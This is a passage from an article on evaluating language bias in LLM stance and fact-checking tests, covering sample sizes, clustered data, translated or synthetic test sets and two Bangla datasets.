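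Translating the posts into English usually helped, and raised Gemma's score in Hindi to 0.55. Showing Gemma four unlabelled English posts with their Hindi translations worked slightly better (0.58), but the same method cut Llama's score in Hindi from 0.28 to 0.12. Four labelled examples in English raised Qwen's score in Hindi from 0.22 to 0.37. Remedies therefore have to be tested on each model, which again requires labelled data in the language.

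### How many examples does a bias test need?

SCRum-9 has about 40 questioning replies per language. Suppose a model finds 70% of them in one language and 60% in another. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of replies. With 40 in each language, this gives 0.10 ± 0.21, or from −0.11 to 0.31. The model could be much better in the first language or slightly better in the second.

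A researcher can also work out beforehand how many examples the test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between recalls of 0.6 and 0.7 requires 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 examples per group. With only 40 per group, the true gap would have to be close to 0.3 for the test to detect it as reliably.

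Questioning replies make up 4.6% of SCRum-9. At that rate, a team would have to label about 7,600 replies per language to find 350 of them, which is more than the whole dataset contains. Searching for likely questions first would reduce the labeling, though a search based on question marks would miss some questions and pick up rhetorical ones.

Comparing groups within one language is even harder. The Russian data contains 29 questioning replies. If these were split evenly between two groups of authors, the margin of error on the same gap would be about 0.35.

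#### Replies to the same post

These calculations assume that every example is independent, but replies to one post resemble each other. They concern the same rumour, often repeat the same joke, and may all be easy or all be hard. A standard correction is

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of replies, m is the average number per post and ρ is the correlation between results for replies to the same post. Czech has 780 replies to 24 posts, so m is 32.5. If ρ is 0.1, the 780 replies carry about as much information as 190 independent ones.

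The value of 0.1 is an assumption. With 0.05 the answer for Czech would be about 300, and with 0.2 about 110. Using 0.1 throughout gives:

| Language | Posts | Replies per post | Effective number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,026 | 1.0 | 1,060 |
| Spanish | 414 | 2.9 | 1,020 |
| Hindi | 220 | 4.4 | 720 |
| Portuguese | 124 | 7.9 | 580 |
| French | 109 | 6.4 | 450 |
| Czech | 24 | 32.5 | 190 |
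| German | 24 | 28.7 | 180 |
| Polish | 23 | 29.7 | 180 |
| Russian | 19 | 23.5 | 140 |

English has 1.4 times as many replies as Czech but more than five times as much information. (The paper's figure of 224 Polish claims looks like a misprint for 24, since only 45 remained after filtering and the total of 2,156 claims fits 24.) Stanceosaurus 2.0 has the same problem, with 1,907 Russian tweets about only 18 claims. Assuming the same correlation, they provide about as much information as 170 independent tweets.

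The correction matters most for comparisons between languages, because each language has its own posts. It matters less when an auditor compares two groups who replied to the same posts, since a hard post affects both groups.

### When almost every answer is "refuted"

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, in which Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in English and 18% in Romanian, shows how a large enough dataset can still fail to measure the right thing.

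The study took 190 claims in each of four languages from EuroVerdict, a European collection of fact-checks. For evidence, each model received the fact-checking article about the claim, after GPT-4o mini had removed sentences that gave away the verdict. The models could answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", although none of the claims was supported.

| | English | German | Greek | Romanian |
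|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted claims, out of 190 | 181 | 109 | 161 | 171 |
| Accuracy of always answering "refuted" | 95% | 57% | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 71% | 25% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 64% | 47% | 34% |

Qwen did best in German, although the paper concludes that both models did best in English and worse in languages with fewer resources. The four languages have different numbers of refuted claims, so the models weren't tested on the same claims in each language. Some of the performance gap could therefore come from harder claims in Greek and Romanian.

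It is unclear what the scores measure. According to the paper, they cover only refuted claims, and an answer is correct only if it is "refuted". But 80.00% is 152 out of 190, and no whole number out of 181 gives that figure. Llama's 70.53% in German is 134 out of 190, although only 109 German claims were refuted. The scores are either ordinary accuracy over all the claims or the share of claims that the model labelled "refuted", rightly or wrongly.

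Under both readings, Llama failed to label at least 137 of the 171 refuted Romanian claims as "refuted". It may have misinterpreted the evidence, or it may have interpreted it well enough but answered "not enough evidence" more readily in Romanian.

Comparing claims with their translations is more informative, because the claims and correct labels stay the same. After GPT-4o mini translated the Romanian claims into English, Llama's score rose from 18% to 51% and Qwen's from 34% to 43%. For the Greek claims, translation raised Llama's score from 25% to 64%, but Qwen's only from 47% to 51%. Language clearly affects Llama's answers, but this comparison can't separate skill from readiness to answer "refuted" either.

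The paper tries to solve that problem by having DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 rate the models' explanations. The average rating fell from 19.0 out of 25 in English to 13.5 in Romanian. The author's own ratings of a sample of 60 claims showed a similar pattern, some evidence that the explanations were worse. But the ratings for political neutrality fell along with those for logic, so the judges may have based every rating on one overall impression.

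Adding supported claims would help more. A model that understands Romanian should accept them and reject the refuted ones, while a model that has only become more cautious will avoid a firm answer on both. Publishing how often each model gave each answer would take little effort and would show what the scores measure.

### Substitutes for native data

#### Translated tests

Translation is the quickest way to make a test set, but it can change the correct label. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) compared translations by open models with human ones. It flagged translations that added or dropped a name or a sensitive word and also differed noticeably in meaning. Most flags concerned cultural content, and translations involving Gujarati, Kazakh and Finnish had the most.

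Sayeedi and colleagues call these changes biases, but many may be mistakes, since a poor translation is more likely to meet both conditions. Either one harms a stance test. For example, if "so-called reform" becomes "reform", the sentence no longer shows that its author disapproves.

Training on translated data can also lower a classifier's scores. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small classifiers either on English rumour replies alone or on those replies plus translations into the other eight languages of SCRum-9. With the translations added, both classifiers scored lower on SCRum-9 in all nine languages, including English.

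#### Judges that like translations

Translationese is the style of translated text, which might include an unusual word order or an idiom carried over from English. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this style affects models that judge text quality.

They chose ten high-resource, ten medium-resource and ten low-resource languages, with 200 reading-comprehension items in each. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compared a human-written answer with a version that a machine had translated into another language and back. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the pairs on which it made the same choice twice:

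bias = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

GPT-4o chose the machine version more often in languages with fewer resources. Judges also tended to prefer text whose representation inside a language model was closer to that of English, and text that a model could predict more easily from its English translation.

A low "bias" score on this measure means that the judge prefers human text. A judge that picks at random scores about 0.5, one that prefers the human version three times out of four scores 0.25, and one that always prefers it scores zero. The human texts may also contain translationese, because they come from Belebele, a parallel dataset in which most versions are probably human translations.

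Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect with extra training that separates signs of translation from the information the judge needs. In one comparison, the score was 0.247 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.083 after the extra training. A small research team could use a judge trained this way, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on text quality, not on stance or truth.

If the same preference affects verdicts, a model might rate a claim translated into Swahili as more credible than the same claim written by a Swahili speaker. An auditor who used only translated claims would overestimate the credibility the model assigns to ordinary Swahili posts. A direct test would compare the model's verdicts on both Swahili versions, with native speakers confirming that the versions mean the same thing.

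#### Labels and posts written by models

Another shortcut is to have a large model label the texts, but it may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose a group has 100 supportive posts, and both models label the same 30 as neutral. The large model's labels then include only 70 supportive posts, and the tested model finds all of them. Its recall appears to be 100% instead of 70%, which can hide a real equal opportunity gap.

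Models can also write the posts. Li and colleagues had each of their five models write replies with a requested stance, then fine-tuned small classifiers on them. These classifiers did better than ones trained on real English data or translations of it. For instance, one classifier scored 0.45 in Hindi after training on DeepSeek's replies, compared with 0.23 after training on the English data.

Those scores may be too high. The models wrote replies to ten SCRum-9 posts per language, and the dataset has only 24 posts in Czech and 19 in Russian. Unless the researchers removed those ten posts from the test, the training data included many of the test rumours. The team also had too few native speakers to check whether the synthetic replies expressed the requested stance. Synthetic posts may be good enough for training, because testing on real posts can reveal their faults, but they are a weak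 basis for a test.

#### Templates from another country

A fixed set of questions is easy to translate but may not suit the places where people speak the language. Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (*Mind the Language Gap*, 2025) translated a library of bias tests from English into Spanish, French, German, Catalan and Luxembourgish. The tests covered subjects such as racism, sexism and politics, and a model passed if it gave the expected unbiased answer. In February 2025, they ran the tests on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

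On average, the models did best in English and worst in Luxembourgish, and the paper concludes that they are more biased in low-resource languages. But the politics questions mostly concern the United States, and the expected answer is to take no side, so they can't show whether a model favours a party in Luxembourg.

The method also makes it hard to tell bias from technical failure. GPT-4o translated and paraphrased the questions as well as answering them, which may have given it an advantage. Its results on the Catalan questions were among the best of any model in any language. The team compared machine translations with human ones in English, Spanish and Catalan, but not in Luxembourgish, where clumsily translated questions could have caused some of the failures.

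Buscemi and colleagues also discarded answers that their software couldn't read. In 14.3% of the combinations of language and subject, this removed more than a tenth of the answers. If a model failed to follow the format more often in Luxembourgish, the remaining answers might not be typical of the model's answers in that language.

### Two studies in Bangla

Bangla has well over 200 million speakers but few labelled datasets. Two recent studies made new datasets, one from local news and the other from translated videos.

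#### Political news

For *Read Between the Lines*, Lia, Dipta and colleagues (2025) collected 200 articles about 46 political events in Bangladesh between 2013 and 2025. Native speakers labelled 95 as critical of the government, 72 as neutral and 33 as leaning towards it. The first two annotators agreed on 73.5% of the articles. Their kappa was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

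A third annotator settled the disagreements after a discussion that took account of each outlet's political affiliation. The "correct" labels for up to 53 articles may therefore depend partly on who published them. A model that recognised the outlet could score higher than one that relied only on the article's text. The dataset would be unsuitable for testing whether outlet names bias a model unless someone relabelled those articles with the names hidden.

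Lia and colleagues tested 28 models, the newest from 2025. The best, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, labelled 74% of the articles correctly. TigerLLM, a Bangla model with 9 billion parameters, reached 68% and beat several much larger models. The models usually recognised criticism best and neutral articles worst.

Some errors arose because Bangla news reports often attach an honorific, such as "Respected Minister", to a politician's name, and models mistook it for praise. Comparing the models' judgments of the same text with and without the honorific would measure this directly. An English dataset translated into Bangla might contain no honorifics and so miss the problem.

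The paper also reports that models label articles as favourable to the government too often. Working back from its rounded scores gives roughly how often three of them used each label:

| | Critical | Neutral | Government-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 95 | 72 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 112 | 45 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77 | 79 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65 | 104 | 32 |

Claude fits the description. Llama overused both partisan labels, while GPT-5 mini overused "neutral". The small number of government-leaning articles limits any comparison of the two sides. Llama found 91% of the critical articles and 76% of the government-leaning ones, but the 95% interval for that 15-point gap runs from about −1 to 31 points.

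#### Health misinformation

Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, started with an English collection of videos about mental health. They kept 286 videos with long enough transcripts, machine-translated the transcripts, and had two native speakers, one of them a health expert, correct the translations. Small models then had to extract the health claims from each transcript and identify the false ones.

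| Model (F1 over all claims, out of 100) | English | Bangla translation |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 23.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 19.9 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7 | 14.9 |

Phi-4 is very unlikely to understand Bangla better than English, so its 21-point gain needs another explanation, which the paper doesn't give. Several steps in the procedure could have produced it. For example, the models had to list the claims in English even when the transcript was in Bangla, so they were translating as well as extracting. If they split or merged claims differently as a result, the score could change even if they judged what was true in the same way.

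The scores also varied greatly between videos. When Farid and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each video and took the average, Phi-4's score in Bangla was only 15.5. Videos without misinformation may have lowered this average if the calculation gave them a zero. In that case, the average would be a poor measure of how well the model handles videos that contain misinformation.

The transcripts are translated from an English-language video collection, so they aren't a sample of what people in Bangladesh hear, even if native speakers correct the language. The collection may leave out local remedies and beliefs altogether. This dataset can be used to test how well a model handles Bangla wording, but the news dataset is better for testing its understanding of Bangladesh.

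### A test for a small budget

A team with little money would do best to study one language and one possible bias, such as whether a model rates Hausa posts as more hostile to a policy when the author belongs to a particular party.

A counterfactual swap within Hausa is the easiest test to start with, because it requires neither translation nor a correct label for every post. It also requires fewer texts than comparing separate groups of posts. If changing the party changes the label on 10% of posts, 8% in one direction and 2% in the other, about 215 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that lean. Detecting the same six-point difference between two separate groups would take about 1,000 posts per group. The team should also measure the noise floor and include a positive control, with Hausa speakers writing the texts for both.

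To find out whether the model is less accurate for one group, the team does need labels. Each group should have similar numbers of posts labelled for, against and neutral. After practising on Hausa examples, at least two native speakers should label each post without seeing its author or outlet. Letting them give a second choice would show which of the model's errors are on posts that people also find hard.

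Labelling is affordable on this scale. Li and colleagues paid annotators about $8,150, or 45 cents per annotation. At that rate, two labels for each of 700 posts, plus a third label for disputed posts, would cost about $800.

Collecting a few replies on each of many claims is better than collecting many replies on each of a few. If the correlation between replies to the same claim (ρ) is 0.1, a team that needs the equivalent of 350 independent replies could use 490 replies, five for each of 98 claims. With 30 replies per claim, it would need nearly 1,400.

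A comparison with English also requires the same claims in both languages, half of them true and half false. Native speakers could write half the claims in Hausa and half in English, and people could then translate each claim into the other language. If the verdicts differed only for claims first written in English, the translation would be a more likely cause than the language. The claims should include local subjects, with evidence supplied in both languages so that the test doesn't depend on what the model's training data included about Nigeria.

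The team should report a confidence interval for every gap, calculated by repeatedly resampling whole claims with all their replies to account for the similarity between replies. An interval like the one for 40 questioning replies, −0.11 to 0.31, is compatible with a serious bias, so the team should publish it instead of reporting no significant difference.
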